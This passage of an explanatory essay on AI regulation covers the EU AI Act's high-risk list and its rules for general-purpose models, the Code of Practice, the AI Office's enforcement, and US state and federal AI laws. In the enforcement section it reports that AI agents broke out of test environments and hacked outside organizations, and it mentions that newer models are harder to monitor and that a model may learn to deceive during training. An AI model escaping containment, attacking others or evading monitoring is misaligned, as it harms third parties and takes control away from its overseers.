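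The 25.4% covers startups, while the Commission's estimate concerned individual applications, so the two are not directly comparable. The institute gave each startup the rating of its riskiest product and did not apply the exemption, and both choices push the figure up. About 11% of cases were unclear, down from 40% in 2023. Part of the difference may come from the method. Five language models voted on each use, and two people then reviewed the result and discussed any disagreement. Reviewers who start from a proposed answer are likely to accept it more often than they would have reached it themselves. The two reviewers still overruled the models on 51 of the 270 startups that they finally rated low-risk. The models had rated 49 of those 51 high-risk.

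Some cases would remain unclear to anyone reading a company's website. Software that plans work shifts may be low-risk if it uses forecasts of customer numbers but high-risk if it uses individual employees' characteristics. Software that predicts breakdowns may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine.

People also have trouble classifying products they know well. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built an online questionnaire that led employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff through the rules for a system they worked on. In the first round, the researchers watched 11 people use it. Several confused their system's intended purpose with possible misuse, and so misclassified it when they reached the banned practices. In the second round, 67 people worked alone, and 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named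 the question about other EU product laws. To answer it, they had to know which of 20 laws covers the product and whether that law requires an outside assessment. The Act and the EU's machinery law also define "safety component" differently.

These are mostly disagreements about words and facts. Nobody in the studies seems to have rejected a classification because of a different theory of AI harm, which gives some support to the idea that a list lets people set theory aside. But the more abstract entries tend to be harder to apply. "Evaluate job candidates" was easy, while "safety component" was again a phrase that people shared but applied differently.

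Neither the appliedAI study nor Schnitzer and colleagues measured how often people who classify the same system separately reach the same answer. The closest figure comes from *AIReg-Bench* (2025), in which three legal experts judged whether technical documents complied with the Act. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which is too low for strong conclusions. Judging compliance is probably harder than judging whether a product is on the list.

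The legislators had expected some trouble deciding which systems were high-risk, so Article 6(5) told the Commission to publish guidelines by February 2, 2026, with a comprehensive list of practical examples that are high-risk and examples that are not. The Commission published a draft, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, in May and took public comments until July 23. A casuist would recognize the approach of giving people clear cases on either side of the line to compare when they can't agree on what a phrase covers.

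### Horizontal, vertical and sectoral rules

The Carnegie Endowment's *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (2023), by Matt O'Shaughnessy and Matt Sheehan, compares the EU's horizontal law with China's rules, which are mostly vertical, meaning that each targets one application or type of AI. One set of Chinese rules, in force since 2022, covers recommendation algorithms, and another, in force since January 2023, covers synthetic images, audio and text. Unlike sectoral rules, these apply to a technology in any industry, so the recommendation rules cover both shopping apps and apps that assign work to delivery drivers.

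O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan think neither the EU nor China takes a purely horizontal or purely vertical approach. Annex III supports this view, since its entries on hiring, credit and asylum could each have been a separate vertical law. Combining them in one law gave them shared definitions and a shared procedure for adding more uses. But the law took more than three years to go from proposal to adoption, and its requirements had to be general enough to cover every use, which is one reason they contain so few numbers. China's regulators took about four months in 2023 to turn draft rules on generative AI into binding ones. They could concentrate on one technology and didn't need a parliament's approval.

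Alex Engler's *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation* (Brookings, 2023) compares the EU with the United States. Engler describes the same reliance on existing agencies and powers, but adds that the U.S. government invested in non-regulatory tools, such as a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and tests of face recognition software. In the case of a hiring tool, the European provider has to check for bias before selling it, while American officials step in, if at all, after someone complains.

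The lists are also harder to undo than American guidance like the EEOC's advice on hiring software. To remove hiring from Annex III, the Commission would have to show that hiring systems no longer pose significant risks and that removing them would not lower the overall level of protection. Parliament or the Council could still object. Parliament and the Council can change any part of the Act, but both must agree.

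Member states give up some freedom in return for this security, because the Act generally prevents them from adding their own restrictions on AI. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the proposal could block legitimate national policies. The final text lets countries pass stricter laws on police face recognition and laws that protect workers better. It also does not affect national child protection laws that are not specific to AI. A European government that copied New York's ban on chatbot toys might therefore struggle to defend it, even if its whole parliament supported the ban.

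## 2022 to 2026: the EU adds rules for models with no single use

The list of uses in the Commission's 2021 proposal could work only if someone had declared a use. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and people were soon asking it for computer code, legal advice, wedding speeches and homework answers. No entry on the list fitted such a product. OpenAI's only clear duty under the proposal would have been to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine.

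An employer could paste 200 résumés into the chatbot and ask it to rank them. Ranking applicants was a high-risk use, but OpenAI hadn't sold the chatbot for that purpose. The proposal transferred a provider's duties to anyone who changed a product's intended purpose, but only if the product was already high-risk. Even an employer who accepted the duties could not have carried them out, because they included checking the training data for bias and only OpenAI knew what was in the data.

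### The negotiation

The Council began working on this gap before ChatGPT existed, because OpenAI's GPT-3 had already shown that one model could do many jobs. The text that governments adopted in December 2022 applied the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that someone might use in a high-risk way, once the Commission had adapted the requirements to such systems. A provider could avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses, in good faith, in its instructions. Governments were still relying on intended purpose, but a provider could now define it by the uses it ruled out.

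Parliament approved its version on June 14, 2023, by 499 votes to 28. That version put duties on the makers of "foundation models", a term Stanford researchers had coined for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Makers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and involve independent experts in testing. Those whose models generated text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. These duties applied regardless of how the model was used or how powerful it was.

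By autumn the negotiators were discussing heavier duties for the strongest models only. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for any foundation model. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, under which developers would publish a description of each model and face no penalties at first. They argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself, which was the reasoning behind the original list of uses. The French and German governments also feared that the Act would hold back Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which were trying to compete with OpenAI. Opponents replied that if model makers had no duties, the burden would fall on smaller European companies that built products on American models and couldn't see inside them.

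The December deal gave every model maker light duties, mostly about documentation, and gave makers of the strongest models heavier ones. Companies could show that they complied by following a code of practice, which gave the three governments part of what they wanted. The threshold for the heavier duties also made agreement easier, because it probably covered GPT-4 and very few other models at the time, none of them European. A French official could accept the deal because it spared Mistral the heavier duties, and a member of Parliament could accept it because OpenAI had to meet them. The French official's reason was bound to weaken as European companies trained larger models.

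### Duties for all models, and more for the strongest

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to:

- write technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for models
- tell companies that build on the model enough about its abilities and limits for them to meet their own duties
- adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law, including respect for owners who have opted out of data mining
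- publish a summary of the content used in training

A company that openly releases a model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), does not have to provide the technical documentation or the information for other companies, unless the model has "systemic risk". All these duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Companies generally have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale before that date, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

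The legislators defined systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the models.

Because capabilities are hard to measure, the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 12 days to reach that total. The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Kaplan's disclosure about Claude models concerned the higher American threshold of 10^26, so it does not show that any of them fell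 below the EU's.

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the 10^25 line or after learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria for designation include the model's size, its benchmark results, how far it can act on its own and how many people use it. Officials presume that a model has a wide reach if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use it. The Commission can move the 10^25 line without a new law, so the line is easier to correct than the eight areas of Annex III.

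Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

Article 25 covers the employer who uses a chatbot to assess résumés. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties for that use. A software company that builds a hiring tool on OpenAI's model and sells it under its own name is already a provider. The original maker must cooperate and supply the information the new provider needs, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Because of that exception, which comes from the Council's 2022 text, the employer can be responsible for a system it cannot examine. It may then be unable to use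 the chatbot this way lawfully, much as American lenders could not use a credit model that kept them from explaining a refusal.

### The Code of Practice

The legislators left it to a code of practice to explain how a company should assess a risk such as loss of control. Independent experts drafted it over ten months, with comments from about a thousand participants, and published it on July 10, 2025. One chapter covers transparency and another copyright. A much longer chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

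A company that follows the safety chapter first writes a framework describing how it will judge its models. For each risk it defines tiers in terms of what a model can do, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. It tests the model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report before release. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The drafters named four risks that every company has to assess this way:

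- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

Signing the Code is voluntary, but signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, while other providers must show compliance another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules overreach. Companies could therefore agree on tests for biological weapons while disagreeing about copyright in training data.

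### A theory of catastrophe or another list

The model rules look more like a theory of AI harm than Annex III does. They rest on the general claim that danger grows with capability, and they apply before anyone has chosen a use for the model. They also require companies to look for systemic risks beyond the four named ones, which would be hard to do without some idea of what makes a risk systemic.

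But the four risks come from different theories. Weapons and cyberattacks are mostly about misuse by people, loss of control is about the AI itself, and manipulation is closest to the worry about deception. A police officer, an AI safety researcher and a consumer advocate could each support the list because of one entry. Nobody ranked the entries or set a limit on acceptable risk. Instead, each company proposes and justifies its own limit. The Code is therefore mostly a list of cases, and the cases are things a model can do rather than purposes for which someone sells it.

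People drew up the list by arguing about which cases belonged on it, and some of their arguments used theories of harm. An early draft also required companies to assess large-scale illegal discrimination. In March 2025 the drafters made this assessment optional, and members of Parliament who had worked on the Act complained that the Code was narrowing what they had agreed.

Each side could cite half of the Act's definition. A weak model can discriminate as easily as a strong one, so discrimination is not obviously "specific" to the most advanced capabilities. But one biased model built into thousands of hiring tools would turn away the same applicants everywhere, which is clearly harm that spreads at scale. The legislators had agreed on a definition that contained both ideas, which left the drafters to choose between them. People mainly concerned about unfair treatment lost more than those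 who fear misuse or loss of control.

Under the final Code, companies should still consider fundamental rights when they search for risks beyond the four they must always assess. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed threats to fundamental rights alongside those four. But a company has to assess cyberattacks every time and discrimination only if it judges the risk systemic, so it will probably put its effort into cyberattacks.

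### What the AI Office has done

For the first year the AI Office could not enforce the duties. In *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported a plan to rely on alerts from independent scientists in the meantime. With little else to use, the Office also held talks with companies. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers, describes these talks as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to The Next Web, the EU spent months seeking access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it.

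Since August 2, 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents, commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Refusing a request or giving misleading answers is itself a violation.

The Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, would not name the companies. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their heavier duties.

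Two incidents that summer gave the Office its first hard case. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three outside organizations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but it found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

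A Scientific Panel of 60 experts helped write further questions. Its members include Charlotte Stix, who co-wrote the 2021 proposal to base AI policy on incompletely theorized agreements. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel and the Office wanted to know about every case in which a model had broken containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

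By early December the Office had not fined anyone. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The Act may not cover the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters in October that this exemption applies to both cases. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the hacked organizations were real. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended to test the agents on Hugging Face. The exemption therefore depends on intended purpose, a concept the rules for models were supposed to avoid. The Commission could instead argue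 that the companies failed to assess risk during internal research. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as such a failure, and the Act's drafters expected companies to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life.

The Office's capacity is also a problem. Agence Europe reported that only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety when Virkkunen answered a question about it earlier in the year. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, three nonprofits, two members of Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned that the heaviest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check companies' computing power figures and test results.

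The Office also lacks technical standards to judge a company by. According to the European Parliament's research service, as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked the European standards bodies to write any for models. The Commission instead points companies to the Code, which it presents as comparable to such standards. But signing the Code does not give a company the legal presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard.

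The Commission probably had practical reasons as well. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines for standards on high-risk systems and published the first one only that month. Engineers know much less about measuring loss of control than the accuracy of a hiring tool, and a standard that takes three years to write could describe tests for models that nobody uses any more. The Code is easier to revise, but it leaves more to the judgment of the companies and the Office.

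### Regulating uses, models or developers

The EU now regulates both uses and models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law on the most advanced AI should instead apply to the large companies that develop it. They would leave narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims, to other laws. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper shortly before joining the White House's science office, so the idea was heard in an administration that was cutting back other AI rules.

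They think rules for uses come too late for the worst dangers. A model that learns to deceive people does so in training, and the businesses that later use it are unlikely to notice. Rules for uses also burden many businesses. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required businesses to write impact assessments for AI that materially affected someone's access to a job. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed one, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

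Their objections to rules for models are mostly about compute. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, outperformed many much larger models at mathematics and coding. Yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 training operations in a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Models of this kind also do better when they have longer to work on a question, and a training threshold doesn't count the compute they use to do so.

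The count is also hard to define. Lawmakers have to decide whether to include a training run that failed and started again. They must also decide whether a model trained below the line counts if the developer's model above the line designed its architecture and the two are equally strong. The EU has answered one of these questions by including artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such questions can be answered, but expect states to answer them differently and companies to train just under the line.

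Some risks don't come from any single model. A spy might steal the design of a new training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep models in check. A developer might also have a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows about them, and the two could be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's controls fail, but a pill that has left the factory doesn't become more dangerous because of what its maker does later. For that reason, American law regulates banks largely as institutions and drugs mainly one product at a time.

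As an example, they draft a law covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing broadly capable AI. Officials could check this spending in a company's accounts more easily than they could audit a training run. Spending also changes more slowly than models do, so legislators would need to update the threshold less often.

The 10^25 compute threshold was partly a way to identify companies with enough money to train the largest models. In 2023, only a handful could afford to cross it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when progress came mainly from larger training runs, regulators could track the few companies that bought the chips and energy, and roughly predict what their next models would do.

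Four cases show where the approaches differ, taking the EU's rules as the example of regulating models and the $1 billion line as the example of regulating developers:

| Case | Rules for uses | Rules for models | Rules for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A startup sells a hiring tool built on a large company's model | Cover the startup | Cover the model's maker | Cover the model's maker |
| A large company's small model matches last year's best | Apply only if someone puts it to a listed use | Miss its systemic risk unless officials designate it | Cover the company |
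| An agent breaks out during a test and hacks another company | No declared use to regulate | Lawyers disagree | Cover the company |
| A small company cheaply trains a dangerous model | Apply only if someone puts it to a listed use | Miss its systemic risk unless officials designate it | Miss the company |

The incidents of summer 2026 are the best evidence for regulating developers. OpenAI and Anthropic failed to contain their own agents, and that failure would have been just as serious if neither company had ever sold the models. If a law covered the companies' activities, no one would have to argue about when a model reaches the market.

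If training keeps getting cheaper, a spending threshold will miss small companies that can do what only the richest could do a year or two earlier. The EU can still cover these companies by designating their models, provided that officials find out about the models in time. Only rules for uses help a rejected job applicant, since neither of the other kinds of rule requires the startup to have a person review the rejection.

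The approaches can also be combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for a law that chooses which companies to cover based on their models and then regulates all their risky activities. The Code comes close to this. It covers companies that have trained a model with systemic risk, and requires them to assign responsibility for risk internally and guard against insider threats.

Regulating developers may also require less agreement about harm at the start. People who worry about different dangers can agree that a company spending billions on AI should tell the government how it handles them. Ball and Ramakrishnan see this as an advantage because they think an early law should mainly help the public find out which risks are real. They deliberately leave open what companies would have to do beyond disclosure. If legislators had to decide whether a company must test its models for bias or for the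 ability to escape, they would face the same choice as the drafters of the Code.

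## 2023 to 2026: US state laws on single uses, and the coalitions behind them

While the EU was working out rules for AI models, US states were passing laws on particular uses of AI. Congress had enacted only narrow AI legislation, so people with complaints about AI products had a better chance of getting a law passed at the state level. In *2025 State of State AI Policy*, the legislation-tracking firm MultiState counts 634 AI bills and 99 new laws in 2024, and 1,208 bills and 144 new laws in 2025.

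Lawmakers kept up nearly the same pace in 2026. By March 20, the bipartisan National Conference of State Legislatures had listed more than 800 bills in 44 states and Washington, D.C., according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). Twenty-nine states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, according to a New York University count reported in Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). The same count stood at 121 at that point in 2025 and 159 by the end of the year. The year-end figure is higher than MultiState's 144, presumably because trackers define AI laws differently.

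Few of these laws govern AI in general. Of the 144 that MultiState counted for 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Another 22 covered only the government's use of AI, and 27 imposed no duties but took steps such as setting up a study group. Only 28 placed specific duties on private companies that build or use AI, mostly in a single industry or for a single use.

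### Hiring software in New York City

New York City passed the best-studied of the laws on single uses, Local Law 144, in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses automated software to choose among candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, using much the same arithmetic as the four-fifths rule in the federal hiring guidelines. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it doesn't stop an employer that publishes very unequal results from continuing to use the software. People who think unequal results are wrong in themselves could support the requirement, and so could people who only wanted applicants to see the results.

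For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers at Cornell University, the institute Data & Society and Consumer Reports had 155 student investigators look up 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13, less than 5% in each case.

This doesn't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. The law applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its software does. One that decides it doesn't need an audit publishes nothing, not even that decision. An employer with no published report may therefore have no such software, may have read the definition narrowly, or may have ignored the law, and an outsider can't tell which. The students also worked in the first months of enforcement, when some employers may still have been catching up. Consumer Reports' *New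 Research* adds that job seekers can't realistically be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

A later audit by the state comptroller found stronger evidence of violations. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible ones at the same companies. The audit called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

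The phrase "substantially assist" caused the same kind of trouble as "safety component" did in the EU. But the EU's 2024 law at least required providers claiming an exemption to register their systems, so officials would have known whom to question.

### Insurance, elections and therapy

Agreement has come more easily on health insurance. Brennen reports that states enacted at least six laws in 2026 restricting how health insurers use AI, including in Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington. The laws typically require a person to review any denial of care that software recommends. Engine, an organization that speaks for startups, reports in its review *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that Colorado's version, HB 1139, also bars insurers from denying coverage based solely on AI-generated data about groups of people. A doctor might support such a law to protect professional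 judgment, and a patient because insurers have an incentive to deny care, without either needing a view about AI in other industries.

But human review can be a formality. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software flagged them. Cigna disputed the account. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026), some of the new laws require insurers to document their decisions well enough to support an appeal. This makes cursory reviews somewhat easier to expose.

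Politicians united against election deepfakes because any of them could be the next victim. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got calls in which a fake Joe Biden voice told them not to vote. By the end of 2025, more than half the states had laws on political deepfakes. Some ban them close to an election, and others require a label.

Courts have been harder to satisfy than legislatures. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on deceptive election content. One required large platforms to block the content, which the judge held conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The other restricted the content itself, which the judge held violated the First Amendment. Legislators can pass a ban without agreeing on the reasons for it, but a state that restricts speech has to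 tell a court what harm it is preventing and why a narrower rule would not work.

States agreed more on their concerns about AI therapy than on how to address them. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy or making treatment decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 for violators. Licensed therapists there may still use it for tasks like scheduling and notes. Nevada enacted a similar restriction. Utah instead allowed mental health chatbots if they identify themselves as AI and companies limit what they do with users' data. In 2026, Colorado restricted AI in therapy and Maine banned therapy chatbots.

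These bans work like professional licensing, in which a state decides who may offer a service, so they depend on what a company offers. Someone who describes a panic attack to a general-purpose assistant may get much the same answers that a banned product would have given, even though the assistant's maker never offered therapy. In 2025, states began passing laws on companion chatbots, which are meant to cover some of these conversations.

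### Colorado's broad law and its replacement

Colorado came closest to copying the EU. In 2024 it passed a law on "high-risk" AI in decisions about jobs, health care, education, housing and other necessities. Companies that built or used such systems had to take reasonable care to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". Those that used them also needed a risk management program and regular impact assessments. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor, signed the law with "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). One was that the law covered discriminatory results even if no one had meant to discriminate.

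The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session, then met again in August and moved the start from February to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's xAI sued, the US Justice Department joined the case, and a court paused enforcement. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that begins on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions. Companies must give notice, keep documentation and respect certain consumer rights. The new law drops several obligations, including the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce it.

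Engine calls this part of a wider retreat from "comprehensive" laws, and Brennen writes of the "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. But the new Colorado law still applies to important decisions in several fields, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that it passed with broad bipartisan support. Legislators kept the law's fairly broad scope and dropped the duty that depended most on a particular theory of harm.

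The theory behind Colorado's first law may have contributed to its repeal, but so may other pressures. Companies objected to the cost of compliance, and the Trump administration was threatening state laws. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also points to the EU's decision to delay its own requirements. These pressures all favored repeal, so we can't tell from one state how much each of them mattered. New York is a partial counterexample, since its Senate passed a Colorado-style bill on algorithmic discrimination in 2026 and sent it to the Assembly.

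### Connecticut's bundle

After Connecticut twice failed to pass a comprehensive AI bill, Governor Ned Lamont signed Senate Bill 5 in May 2026. Its 39 sections cover companion chatbots, hiring software, social media and labels for AI-generated content, among other things. The law also requires employers to disclose when layoffs are related to AI, and it includes a program that lets companies test products under relaxed rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* lists start dates from October 2026 to January 2028. Morrison Foerster (2026) contrasts this approach, which puts requirements on certain high-risk uses, with a comprehensive regime.

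The hiring rules passed only in a limited form. According to Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, they rely on disclosure, require no risk assessments and do not address "algorithmic discrimination", a term that had drawn scrutiny elsewhere. They apply to systems that employers deploy on or after October 1, 2027.

A package like this can pass without majority support for each part. A legislator who cares about children and chatbots may accept the hiring rules to get the chatbot sections passed, and another may do the reverse. This is a bargain rather than a case-level agreement, and it may be less durable. If employers ask for the repeal of the hiring rules in 2028, the legislator who voted for the chatbot sections has no reason of their own to defend the hiring rules.

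The laws differ most on what to do when software gives unequal results to different groups:

| Law | Main duty on private employers | Unequal results without intent |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2021 | Yearly bias audit, with a published summary | Employer must publish them, with no pass mark |
| Colorado, 2024 (never in force) | Risk program and impact assessments | Duty of care to avoid them |
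| Illinois, in force since 2026 | Notice to workers | Forbidden |
| Texas, in force since 2026 | Very little | Not enough alone to prove a violation |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Notice and documentation | No new duty |
| Connecticut, from October 2027 | Disclosure | No new duty |

Existing discrimination law still applies in all of these places. Epstein Becker Green sees a second generation of employment laws in 2026 that make employers prove their software does not discriminate. But two of its examples, the Colorado and Connecticut laws, rely mainly on disclosure, which people can agree to require even when they disagree about disparate impact.

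### Agreement between states and agreement between parties

Brennen finds that the parties are increasingly legislating on the same topics. Democratic Connecticut and Republican Nebraska both passed laws in 2026 on pricing that adjusts automatically. Both parties have also passed laws on companion chatbots. By July, about 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

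Yet the share of laws with sponsors from both parties barely moved, from 32% in 2025 to 31% in 2026. Counting only primary sponsors, it fell from 11% to 7%. States are mostly acting in parallel. Legislators in Iowa and Washington never had to vote on the same text, so they never found out whether they could agree on it. A national law would require their members of Congress to vote on the same text.

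Companies that operate nationally would like the parties to try. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) describes a technology trade association's complaint that varying definitions and duties raise costs and create legal uncertainty. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative group, thinks the problem is exaggerated. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had spoken of fifty states going in "fifty different directions" and cited 1,200 bills. The institute replied that only 26 of the bills introduced in 2025 had become laws that directly regulated AI companies.

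### The vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban so that states enforcing such laws would risk losing federal money for broadband. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

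Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who offered the amendment, said the ban would let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Tennessee has a music industry and passed a law in 2024 protecting singers' voices from AI imitation. Blackburn first negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that made some exceptions for such laws, then rejected it as too weak. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, argued that states must be able to protect their own citizens. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the House bill, said she hadn't known the ban was in it and objected that the ban violated states' rights.

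Others opposed the ban for reasons that had more to do with the harms of AI. Forty attorneys general from both parties wanted to keep prosecuting scams and deepfakes. Unions worried about workers, and the nonprofit Common Sense Media worried about children. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in the *New York Times* that AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year freeze and that Congress should set a national transparency standard for the strongest models.

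Senators agreed less than the tally suggests. The vote came before dawn, during a long series of votes on amendments, after the compromise had collapsed and the ban was certain to lose. Cruz voted to remove his own provision. A good many senators would probably have backed the ban in a secret ballot a week earlier.

The opponents also agreed only on rejecting a proposal, which is easier than agreeing on the text of a law. Blackburn wanted Congress to pass protections for children and for privacy before it displaced state laws, so she did not oppose preemption itself. Amodei was willing to let a federal standard replace state rules on the same subject. The governors' argument was about who should decide, and a good federal law would not fully answer it. A bill that combined strict child-safety rules with broad preemption would have split the opponents, even if none of them had changed their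 mind about July's vote.

The opposition held together a second time. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that in November 2025 Republican leaders were again looking for a way to block state laws. Supporters tried to attach preemption language to the annual defense bill, but Engine writes that they failed amid opposition from both parties.

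### The December order and the March framework

President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025, that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and explore withholding some broadband funding from the states that had them. The order applied the administration's argument against disparate impact to AI, singling out Colorado's 2024 act on the grounds that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal results.

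An executive order can't preempt state law by itself, so the order also asked the president's advisers to recommend a federal statute that would. It told them not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, on computing and data-center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on how states buy and use AI themselves. But the order doesn't expressly stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

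No single principle covers the three exemptions. States control their own purchasing, data centers involve local land and electricity, and hardly any politician wants to campaign against protecting children. The exemptions seem to reflect what the July coalition would fight over. Opponents of preemption would struggle to rebuild that coalition against a bill that had already satisfied its most popular members.

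The White House published the recommendations in March 2026 as *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It asked Congress to preempt state laws that unduly burden AI, and argued that states should not regulate how companies develop models because that is a national matter. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers over data centers, and control of their own use of AI. The White House also asked Congress for measures on child safety and creators' rights, which had both been among Blackburn's concerns.

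"Child safety" is a much vaguer category than a toy ban, and what it covers matters more now that it may decide whether a state law survives. Suppose a state requires companies to test any chatbot before release if minors might use it. Supporters would call this child safety, but a company with one model for all its customers would see it as a rule on AI development, which the framework would preempt.

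State lawmakers seem to have noticed the list. Brennen found that they moved toward child safety, consumer protection and data centers in 2026, and that 10 fewer states had enacted an AI law by July than at the same point in 2025. Both changes could have happened without the order. Brennen found no clear sign that states with more broadband money at stake had held back.

### Deliberate attempts at common ground

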